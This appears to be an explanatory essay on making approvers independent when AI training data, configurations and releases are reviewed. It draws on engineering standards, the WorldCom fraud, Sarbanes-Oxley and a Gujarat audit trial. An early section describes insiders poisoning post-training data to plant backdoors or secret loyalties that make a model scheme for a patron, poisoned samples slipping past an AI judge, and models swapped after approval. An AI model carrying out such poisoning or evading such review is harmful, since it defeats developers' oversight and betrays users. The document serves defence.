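# Reviewer independence in AI change approval when approvers answer to the same managers as authors

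## What a second approver is for, and what makes one independent

Change approval is a rule that a change to data, code, a configuration or a release takes effect only after someone other than its author has agreed to it. At software companies, a colleague routinely reads and approves a programmer's edit before it joins the product. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly apply the rule to training data, to the settings they use to train and run models, and to the decision to release a model to customers.

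Requiring a second approver is a type of two-person rule, which prevents anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. Security staff also call this two-party control or two-person integrity. A vault that opens only for two people with two keys works the same way.

Such controls need a second person who is free to say no. That freedom depends heavily on the reporting line, the chain of managers who decide a person's tasks, pay, promotion and dismissal. Two engineers on one team usually answer to the same manager, and any two employees of a company eventually answer to the same chief executive. If their shared superior wants the change, the approver has to weigh its merits against their own career prospects. Reviewer independence means that a reviewer can decide against a change, and act on that decision, without depending on the people who want it.

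### One change, from author to release

In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer at an AI company works on post-training, where developers use smaller sets of chosen examples to shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a vast body of text. Users have complained about muddled answers on income tax, so the engineer collects 4,000 sample conversations with good answers and wants to train the next model on them.

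An engineer who wants to add conversations to the training set puts the file in a holding area that training jobs cannot read, with a short note on where the conversations came from, why she wants to add them and what checks she has run. A reviewer reads the request and a sample of the file, looks into the source, and then approves the request, refuses it or returns it with questions. If the reviewer approves, the system copies the file into the training set and logs both names. Some days later, another engineer drafts the configuration file for the training run, which lists the data sets and their weights, and a second person must approve it too. After training, testers examine the model, and whoever has authority over releases decides whether customers get it.

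The change needs approval at three points, and approvers see less of the data at each one. The data reviewer can read the tax conversations. The person who approves the configuration sees only the data set's name and a number beside it. Whoever approves the release sees only test scores. If the data reviewer misses a bad example, probably no one else will look at it directly.

Approval also has to apply to an exact version of the file. If the engineer can swap the file after approval, the version used may be one the reviewer never saw. In *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe the same kind of swap at the end of the process, where an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the genuine one. They propose checksums of the model's weights (short codes that change if the weights change), signatures on the saved stages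 of training, and a provenance check at each step.

Mistakes are the easiest thing for a reviewer to report. For example, a tenth of the conversations in the file might use last year's tax rates, or the file might contain questions that the testers plan to use later, which would inflate the scores. The author and her manager both want to know about such mistakes, so a reviewer loses nothing by reporting them.

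A rogue employee is harder to catch because they are trying to get their own change past the reviewer. This is a particular concern for post-training data. Most of it comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Outsiders can plant text on the open web and hope that a developer collects it for the first stage of training, but they cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text. They list recruits of foreign intelligence services, ideologues and employees with a grievance among the people who might try to poison it, and they note that junior researchers and engineers work with the training pipelines every day.

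Such a person could plant anything from a backdoor, where a trigger phrase switches on harmful behaviour, to a secret loyalty. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a sophisticated form in which the model needs no trigger and schemes for its patron across many situations. They add that the same poisoning method might produce either result, depending on how capable the model is. They judged the models they considered incapable of such scheming and expected that to change in the near future.

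A reviewer has the company's support when objecting to a rogue colleague's change, but loses it when the change comes from an improper order. Suppose an engineer's manager tells her to slip in conversations that steer users towards a business partner's tax software, and to describe the file as a routine fix. A reviewer who objects is opposing the manager, who also writes the reviewer's appraisal if they work on the same team. The manager may already have spoken to the reviewer about the change. Executives can also give such orders, so they are another possible source of secret loyalties.

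Independence does not make an approver better at spotting poisoned data, though. Banerjee and Aarne report on an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. In other work they cite, a model learned both a trigger and the harmful response by generalising, so neither had to appear in the training data. A person reading a sample of 4,000 tax conversations has no obvious advantage over the AI judge. Data review can therefore be only one layer of defence, and Banerjee and Aarne pair it with secure infrastructure, tests of the finished model, and monitoring of the model in use.

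### Anthropic's recommendation of 2023

AI companies first adopted the two-person rule for security. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) described two-party control as necessary for securing advanced AI systems, and Anthropic wanted it in every system used to develop, train, host and deploy them. Under its design, no employee has standing access to the most critical environments. Anyone who needs to get in asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and receives access for a limited time.

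Anthropic argued that large technology companies already worked this way to resist advanced attackers and insiders, and that small laboratories could do the same. It paired the measure with two existing frameworks for secure software development, which together give a deployed model a chain of custody back to the company that built it. It also suggested that governments could write both practices into their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. At the time, Anthropic said it was implementing both.

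In this design, the coworker approves access, not a particular change. A coworker who grants two hours on a training system has agreed that a colleague has a reason to be there, but may never see what the colleague does in that time. The post also leaves open who the coworker is. That hardly matters for theft and misuse of models, the dangers Anthropic chiefly had in mind, because a thief with a stolen password has to fool a second person, and any alert coworker could be that person. It matters a great deal if the requester and the approver have the same boss, and the boss wants the access granted.

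### Independence in two engineering standards

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and cars faced this problem long before AI companies did, and some of them defined independence. One set of definitions comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards. Its standard 1012 covers checking that software meets its requirements and serves its users, and a non-binding annex divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005). A later revision also covers systems and hardware (IEEE, 2025). The three-part division is still in use, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that AI agents write, takes it as a starting point.

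Technical independence means reviewers had no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They should use their own test tools, or at least examine any shared ones for faults that could hide errors. The aim is a fresh view, since people close to a solution overlook its subtler flaws.

Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the review. According to IEEE, the reviewers choose which parts to examine, by what methods and on what schedule. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' permission or facing direct or indirect pressure from them.

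Financial independence means that the developers don't control the review budget. If they did, they could spend the reviewers' money on their own problems when a project ran late, and the review would stop half-way even though nobody had forbidden it.

IEEE then rates five common arrangements on each count:

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
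| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who sit in on the developers' reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

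In the modified arrangement, the reviewers work for a separate company and have their own budget, but they lose some managerial independence because they report to a contractor that does some or all of the building. Having a different employer therefore does not guarantee full independence. Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people.

Most change approval inside an AI company would fall in the bottom two rows. IEEE warns that internal reviewers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, that peer pressure may soften their testing, and that the developers control their funds. Organisations default to this internal form when nobody has specified how independent the review should be. Its advantage is that insiders know the system. An outsider might need weeks to learn what a colleague sees at once in the tax file.

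The second standard, ISO 26262 (International Organization for Standardization, 2018), covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It requires carmakers and suppliers to carry out "confirmation measures": reviews of the main safety documents, an audit of the process, and an assessment of whether the system is safe. The standard defines four levels of independence for the people who do this work, and the level required depends on the hazard.

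| Level | Who carries out the confirmation measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | A different person from the author; the measure itself is a recommendation |
| I1 | A different person from the author; the measure is compulsory |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority |

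A plain two-person rule requires only I1. The tax engineer's reviewer can sit at the next desk and still count as "a different person". I2 requires the reviewer to have a different immediate boss, though the two bosses may well report to one director. I3 requires the reviewer to work in a different department, one that doesn't depend on the author's department for money or for the decision to ship. Two departments of one company still share a chief executive, so none of the four levels puts the reviewer beyond that person's authority.

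ISO also has the assessor judge whether the system is safe, while another person, the one responsible for release, decides on the evidence whether it is ready for production. An assessor can therefore be fully independent and still only be able to advise. ISO is less strict about who plans safety work. It allows the project manager, who has a schedule to meet, to also serve as the safety manager, who schedules the confirmation measures.

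### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose that a reviewer misses a bad change with probability p. Two reviewers look at it, and either can stop it, so it gets through only if both miss. If their misses had nothing to do with each other, this would happen with probability p². In practice people tend to miss the same things. Let r be the correlation between their misses, running from 0 (one reviewer's miss is no guide to the other's) to 1 (they always miss the same changes). Then both miss with probability

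p² + r·p(1 − p).

To see why, suppose a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0. Each reviewer's score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the covariance of the two scores is r·p(1 − p). The chance that both reviewers miss is the product of the means plus the covariance, or p² + r·p(1 − p). The results below are for reviewers who each miss one bad change in ten.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Chance that one misses, given that the other has |
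|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, adding the second reviewer cuts failures to a tenth. At r = 0.5, the same reviewer working just as hard cuts them by slightly less than half. The formula assumes that both reviewers are equally good, that neither relaxes because the other is also looking, and that a refusal by either one actually stops the change.

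Reviewers can tend to miss the same bad changes even without pressure from their managers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that independently written versions of a program failed in correlated ways. One possible reason is that some problems are hard for everybody. Suppose one bad change in five is well hidden, and two reviewers who never speak each miss half of the hidden ones and none of the rest. Each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes, and 5% get past both. That is five times the 1% expected if their misses were unrelated, and it corresponds to an r of about 0.44.

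The remedy for this kind of correlation is what IEEE calls technical independence, where the reviewer has different tools, assumptions and training from the author. Using an AI model as the second reviewer raises the same problem. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) sets out five classes of separation for checks on AI agents' work, from an agent checking itself up to a check by a separate qualified person, team or organisation. A different prompt or model is not enough to put a second AI call in the top two classes. To reach the fourth class, the checker must also have no power to change the work, the policy or the criteria.

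An order from above works differently. It is a common-cause failure, one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Let c be the share of bad changes that come by order of someone whom all the approvers obey. Those pass every time, however many people sign. Let the approvers judge the other bad changes separately, each missing with probability p, and let n be the number of approvers. The share of bad changes that pass is

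c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Take c = 2% and p = 0.1, both chosen purely for illustration.

| Approvers | Bad changes that pass | Ordered changes among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.98% | 67% |
| 3 | 2.10% | 95% |
| 5 | 2.00% | Nearly all |

The benefit of adding an approver falls from a great deal for the second to almost nothing for the fifth. Approvers under the same superior can never bring the total below c, however many there are or however skilled they are. As they catch mistakes and rogue colleagues, a growing share of the remaining bad changes are ones somebody ordered. A company that counts only signatures would still see its safeguards as growing stronger with each added approver.

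If one of the two approvers is replaced by someone the superior cannot command, who misses ordered changes at the same 10% rate as any others, the ordered share that passes falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the total from 2.98% to 1.18%. That total is lower than it would be with five approvers who are all inside the reporting line.

This result depends on the outsider's refusal being final. If the superior overrules half of the outsider's refusals of ordered changes, the total rises to 2.08%, slightly worse than with five obedient insiders. If the superior overrules all of them, the outsider has no effect and the total returns to 2.98%.

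The floor at c also holds only if insiders always obey orders. Suppose instead that each of five insiders decides separately whether to obey, does so four times in five, and otherwise reviews the change as usual. An ordered change then gets past any one of them with probability 0.82 and past all five with probability 0.37, so the total drops to about 0.74%. More signatures therefore help if approvers decide separately whether to obey, which a superior who speaks to all of them beforehand is trying to prevent.

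A manager can also control a review without giving orders. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) examines automated systems in which separate components must agree before a high-risk action goes ahead. Physically separating the components does not make them independent if one upstream party controls the policy, the updates, the credentials or the inputs they accept. By the same reasoning, a human reviewer is not independent of a manager who writes the review guidelines, decides which samples the reviewer sees, or holds an administrator account that can switch off the approval step.

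### Four questions for any approval rule

An organisation chart shows some of this and hides the rest. Four questions bring out most of what matters in a particular arrangement.

1. Who chooses the approver? An author free to pick from twenty qualified colleagues can learn which of them reads least. A manager who assigns reviewers can do the same on a larger scale. The choice of what the approver gets to see belongs here too, which is why IEEE leaves it to the reviewers.

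2. Who controls the approver's career? Levels I2 and I3 of the car standard address this directly, the one by separating immediate superiors and the other by separating departments. Pay and promotion are the obvious levers, and the budget of the approver's team is a quieter one. Bank supervisors have a related idea in effective challenge, critical review by people with the incentives, competence and influence to change the outcome.

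3. Who can overrule a refusal? Somebody usually can, often for good reason, since reviewers make mistakes and emergencies happen. Auditors speak of management override when senior managers bypass controls that bind everyone below them. A good deal depends on how the system records it. Under the scheme in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a change that goes ahead despite a failed check carries the result "waived" and never "pass", and the waiver has a limited scope and an end date.

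4. Who learns of the refusal? If only the author and the shared manager know, the manager can send the change to a more obliging reviewer and leave no trace. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* treats this as a separate test: whether the people who carry out an action can also suppress contrary accounts of it and make their own version the official one. An approver without a veto still has some power if a refusal goes automatically to someone outside the reporting line, such as a board member or a regulator, because the superior then has to explain the decision to a person they do not employ.

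## WorldCom and the rules on auditor independence

At WorldCom, once among the largest American telephone companies, employees who doubted false accounting entries believed they had few or no safe ways to object. Between 1999 and 2002, the finance staff put more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries into the company's books, mostly at the direction of Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by three directors who joined the board after the fraud came out, gives the fullest account. They could not interview Sullivan, his two senior deputies or the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, so their account of those men's reasons relies on emails, documents and the memories of colleagues.

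### How the entries got through

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. Investors watched these costs as a share of revenue. WorldCom reported about 42% quarter after quarter, when the true figure was typically above 50%. In 1999 and 2000 the finance staff hid the difference by drawing down about $3.3 billion of reserves, money set aside for bills that had not yet arrived. By the end of 2000 they had used nearly all the reserves they could draw on.

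From early 2001, WorldCom recorded running costs as purchases of equipment. An expense reduces profit at once, while an equipment purchase goes on the books as an asset and reduces profit a little each year. In the second quarter of 2001, moving $560 million this way turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a reported profit of $159 million.

A manager had suggested much the same thing in July 2000. David Myers, the controller, and Buford Yates, who ran general accounting, considered it and told him they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. Nine months later, both men helped carry it out. Beresford and colleagues concluded that the decision was Sullivan's and that Myers and Yates had at least cooperated.

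WorldCom's approval rule for capital spending required a form called an Authorization for Expenditure for each project, but the false assets had none. General accounting staff entered them directly in the head-office ledger after the quarter had closed, using what accountants call top-side entries. For the first one, a manager received a single page of amounts and account numbers and booked $771 million, part of which came from another reserve. She had no concerns at the time because she often booked entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support.

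Two other departments then had to change their records to match. Property Accounting kept the list of the company's assets, and Capital Reporting tracked its spending. Staff in both could see that something was wrong, and their resistance grew over the five quarters.

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2001 | $544 million | General accounting booked the entry and the other departments adjusted their records |
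| Spring 2001 | $560 million | Employees shared their doubts with each other, and one began looking for another job |
| Summer 2001 | $743 million | Property Accounting moved the earlier sums out of an account that the outside auditors planned to test |
| Autumn 2001 | $841 million | Property Accounting would not book the entry, and a manager in Capital Reporting refused to work on it |
| Early 2002 | $818 million | The head of Property Accounting refused to book it, and said nobody in his group would |

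None of these refusals stopped an entry. In the last two quarters, Betty Vinson, an accountant in general accounting, booked the entries that Property Accounting refused to book. When the Capital Reporting manager refused, his boss did the work himself.

The same thing had happened with the reserves. The acting finance chief of UUNET, a subsidiary, refused to release $50 million even after Myers threatened to fly to Washington and book it himself, so Vinson made the entry at head office. Dolores DiCicco, who ran finance for the wireless division, refused several times to make a $150 million entry, including to Sullivan directly, and told her team not to accept any such order. A manager in general accounting made it anyway. The people who refused had no power to stop others from making entries in their part of the ledger.

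One refusal did hold. The managers of domestic line costs refused to release another $60–70 million from reserves and took the matter to the chief operating officer, who agreed that they should not leave the reserves short. Myers and Yates stopped asking that group. The next quarter, the finance chiefs started recording line costs as assets.

### Why people went along

Employees believed that objecting forcefully to something Sullivan had ordered would cost them their jobs, and WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi. Sanjeev Sethi, the head of Capital Reporting, feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. Other employees trusted Sullivan, who had won a magazine's award for finance chiefs in 1998, and supposed that he had found a loophole. Many staff accountants, including some with professional qualifications, told Beresford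 and colleagues that they saw their job as simply entering numbers. When someone did ask, senior managers could answer that the matter was settled at the company-wide level. Employees couldn't check this because each department saw only its own figures.

Some employees did raise objections with senior management. According to an internal audit memo reported by CNN Money (2002), Troy Normand, who had passed on the instructions for the first entry, took his concerns to Sullivan. A University of New Mexico teaching case recounts that Normand and Vinson planned to resign, but Sullivan persuaded them to stay by saying that the transfer was legal and that he would take full responsibility. Despite this promise, both later pleaded guilty to fraud, and Vinson went to prison for five months.

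WorldCom's policy was for employees to take complaints to their manager, human resources or the legal department. Human resources received two complaints about accounting ethics. The company acted on neither, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards. Nobody seems to have taken concerns about the accounts to internal audit before April 2002, and some employees avoided it because they understood that it reported to Sullivan.

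### Internal audit and the request for delay

They were largely right. Internal audit, under its vice president Cynthia Cooper, reported to Sullivan in most respects. Beresford and colleagues thought this made it harder for her team to challenge him, and they named three further weaknesses. Until early 2002 the team examined operations and left the accounts to the outside auditors. The audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors, had little say in what the team examined or whether anyone fixed the problems it found. The team was also understaffed, with one internal auditor for every 3,111 WorldCom employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at comparable companies.

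Managers also controlled what the auditors could see. In July 2001 Myers told the employee who ran security for the accounting system to keep internal audit out of the area that held head-office adjustments, and the employee complied. Late that year the audit team received a chart showing $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. One auditor asked what it was. The final report left out most of the sum, and a footnote mentioned line costs among the exclusions. One employee recalled that the team did not want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard" while it worked for him.

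Ebbers resigned in April 2002, and in May KPMG replaced Arthur Andersen as outside auditor. Cooper then brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending. On 29 May Sethi mentioned "prepaid capacity", the label on the false assets. Once one of Cooper's managers had access to the journal system, he quickly found an entry because the amount was huge and round.

On 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to delay the audit until the third quarter and then to look only at the second quarter's figures. WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2002), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, describes the request and the days that followed. Sullivan later told the audit committee that he had planned to write the assets down in the second quarter. The company had already announced a charge of $15–20 billion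 on other assets for that quarter. If Cooper had waited, he could have hidden the write-down of the false assets in that larger charge before she looked.

Cooper carried on, and around 12 June she and a colleague contacted Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee. Bobbitt brought in Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge of the audit. Cooper wanted to tell the full committee at its meeting on 14 June, but the two men thought it was too early. On 17 June Myers admitted to her that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. On 20 June Sullivan asked Bobbitt for more time before the committee was told, but Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that afternoon. Five days later the board dismissed Sullivan, and WorldCom (2002) announced improper transfers of $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the first quarter of 2002.

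Sullivan had authority over Cooper's department but not over Bobbitt. The audit committee could summon Sullivan, hear an accountant contradict him, and recommend his dismissal. It had held those powers throughout the fraud, but it met for only three to five hours a year, and nobody had brought it the evidence. It also helped that KPMG had never approved the accounts in question, so it had no earlier opinion to defend.

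### The outside auditor

Andersen had audited WorldCom since at least 1990 and called it a "crown jewel" among its clients. From 1999 to 2001, WorldCom paid the firm $7.8 million to audit the parent company, $6.6 million for audits that other countries required, and about $50 million for consulting, tax work and help with lawsuits. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew of the false assets. They could not say how much the fees affected Andersen's work because its staff would not speak to them.

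Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, identified risks and relied on the company's controls to deal with them, doing only limited testing of the accounting entries. The SEC's chief accountant had warned in 1999 that the managers responsible for such controls are the same people who commit this kind of fraud. In June 2001, Andersen's team held a session on how WorldCom might falsify its accounts. The team identified both improper recording of costs as assets and top-side entries as possible methods, judged them unlikely, and did not change its audit plan. Andersen asked every quarter for a list of significant top-side entries, but its files contain no such list. WorldCom repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the general ledger, and Andersen never told the audit committee about the refusals.

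### What Sarbanes-Oxley repairs

The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* became law on 30 July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. Congress was also responding to the collapse of Enron, another Andersen client. Most of the Act's provisions on independence address something that went wrong at WorldCom.

| Section | Weakness | Rule for listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Executives dominated the relationship with the auditor, and staff had no safe place to complain | The audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and must take anonymous complaints about accounting |
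| 303 | Managers withheld records from the auditor and altered others | Officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, may not coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor to make the accounts misleading |
| 201 and 202 | Other services earned Andersen far more than the audit | The auditor may not also provide bookkeeping, internal audit and several other services; the committee must approve permitted ones, such as tax work |
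| 203 | One firm audited the company for over a decade | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must rotate off after five years |
| 206 | Auditors may go easy on a company they hope to join | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year |
| 806 | Employees feared dismissal | Companies may not retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud |

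Section 301 does the most to change who the reviewer answers to. KnowledgeLeader's *Title 1*, a summary of the Act for auditors, notes that every member of the audit committee must be independent. In practice, members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, so executives cannot cut off funding for an inquiry.

The other provisions are narrower. Section 203 requires the audit partners to rotate but lets the firm stay, so a new lead partner inherits the firm's earlier opinions and its interest in keeping the client. Section 303 covers only pressure on the outside auditor, so it would not have applied to Sullivan's request that Cooper wait. Section 806 protects employees who report fraud or breaches of the SEC's rules. An engineer at a listed AI company who refused to approve a dangerous training file would not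 be protected unless the company was also deceiving its investors.

Even employees whom section 806 does cover had little success at first. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) found that in the first three years only 3.6% won relief at the initial stage, a Department of Labor investigation, and 6.5% won on appeal. In 2010 Congress gave employees more time to file a complaint, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

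### Two reporting lines for internal audit

Internal auditors are employees, so someone inside the company has to handle day-to-day matters such as their expenses, leave and office space. Their profession separates this administrative reporting from functional reporting, which covers the decisions that shape the work: what the team may examine, its plan and budget, who receives its findings, and who may appoint or remove its head.

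The Institute of Internal Auditors published the Global Internal Audit Standards in 2024, and they took effect in January 2025. Under these standards, the chief auditor reports functionally to the board, usually through its audit committee. The chief auditor normally reports administratively to the chief executive or someone of similar rank. The board authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal, and meets the auditor without executives present. At WorldCom, much of both the functional and the administrative reporting went to Sullivan.

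Splitting an auditor's reporting lines between the board and management works only if the board uses its authority. If a board committee approves whatever plan the executives have already agreed, the auditor reports to the board only formally. Management also keeps some influence, since a chief auditor's pay and daily comfort may still depend heavily on its opinion. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a board committee deciding a data reviewer's pay, caseload and dismissal, while an engineering manager provides the desk and computer.

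### Management override as a risk in every company

Auditing standards no longer let an auditor conclude that management override is unlikely at a particular client. International Standard on Auditing 240 treats override as a significant risk in all companies, because managers can bypass controls that otherwise seem to work well, and nobody can predict how. American auditors received similar rules in October 2002.

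Both sets of rules require auditors to perform three kinds of test. They select journal entries and other adjustments, especially those made at the end of a period, and look for the evidence behind them. They review management's estimates for bias and compare last year's estimates with what later happened. They ask whether any large transaction outside the normal course of business has a believable purpose.

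The American standard lists warning signs in journal entries: round numbers, little or no explanation, seldom-used accounts, entries made after the books have closed, and entries by people who do not usually make them. The entries behind WorldCom's false assets showed several of these signs. An auditor who followed the standard and had access to the ledger would have had a good chance of finding them, as Cooper's manager did. But the tests depend on that access, and they happen too late to prevent an override. An AI company could run similar tests by having someone outside the reporting line pull for review every change that skipped normal approval or was made under an administrator's account.

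### Whether audits improved

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act was the cause was weak. The Act applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, so researchers had few similar companies to compare them with. Reporting may also have improved because stock exchanges changed their rules in those years and executives had just seen others go to prison.

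Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) offers a better comparison. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, than those it couldn't. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managed earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the result suggests that auditors work harder when an outsider may check them. It provides little evidence on whether audit committees or partner rotation had any effect.

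PCAOB inspectors still find many audits in which the auditors did not gather enough evidence for their opinions. The share was 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. A weak audit also does not mean that the accounts were false.

Critics also object that the audited company still pays its auditor. Section 301 moved the choice of auditor from executives to directors, but an audit firm that raises problems can still lose the client. The directors are also paid by the company and usually need its nomination to keep their seats. A more radical remedy would assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as researchers later tried in the Indian state of Gujarat. The American reforms let companies keep paying their auditors and added a public inspector.

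### Changes to American oversight in 2025 and 2026

That inspector, the PCAOB, has had its budget cut, and some of its independence from politics looks less secure. Most of its funding comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms don't control its income, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the PCAOB into the SEC, but the plan failed on a procedural ruling in the Senate. The SEC (2026) then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chairperson's pay by 52%. Later in January the SEC (2026) named a new chairman and three new members, after six months under an acting chairman.

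The SEC has meanwhile set up its own group to pursue auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer against them, though it has not announced this. In Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* (2026), the official in charge gives an audit with no engagement quality reviewer as an example of the failures the group will look for. This reviewer is a second qualified person who must judge the main conclusions of a public company's audit.

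The PCAOB's other plans point towards lighter supervision. In August, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the board intended to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board had already delayed a 2024 standard on how audit firms check the quality of their own work, and its new chairman had asked staff to look for requirements it could drop, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The board has since proposed to rescind parts of the standard, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes, including the requirement that the largest audit firms bring in an outside expert to judge whether their quality controls work.

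## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: the Gujarat audit trial

American companies still pay their own auditors, as do factories, farms and mines in most countries that require outside audits. Starting in 2009, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, ran a trial on several hundred industrial plants to see what happened when someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

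### The system before the trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

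These safeguards did little good. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants could also shop around, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors business. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

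To check the auditors' readings, the researchers had staff from independent engineering colleges take the same readings at the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the usual system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

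### What the researchers changed

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
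- Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The rate of false compliance reports fell by about 80%, from 29% to about 5%. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for which kinds of plant filed, the fall was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

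Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. A stricter analysis, comparing each firm's readings with the engineers', found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

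Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. Part of that figure comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly moved, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. More truthful audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants slightly over the limit.

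### Which part made the difference

The trial measured the combined effect of the four parts on false reporting and pollution, both of which fell. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the trial did not estimate what random assignment or the central pool would have achieved alone. The pool also paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, so the trial cannot separate the effect of changing who paid them from the effect of paying them more.

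Pay for accuracy began a year later than the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. The comparison group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started, and something else may have changed for those plants at the new year.

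The evidence on re-measurement is weaker. Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. Audit firms recently checked this way then reported more accurately at old-system plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

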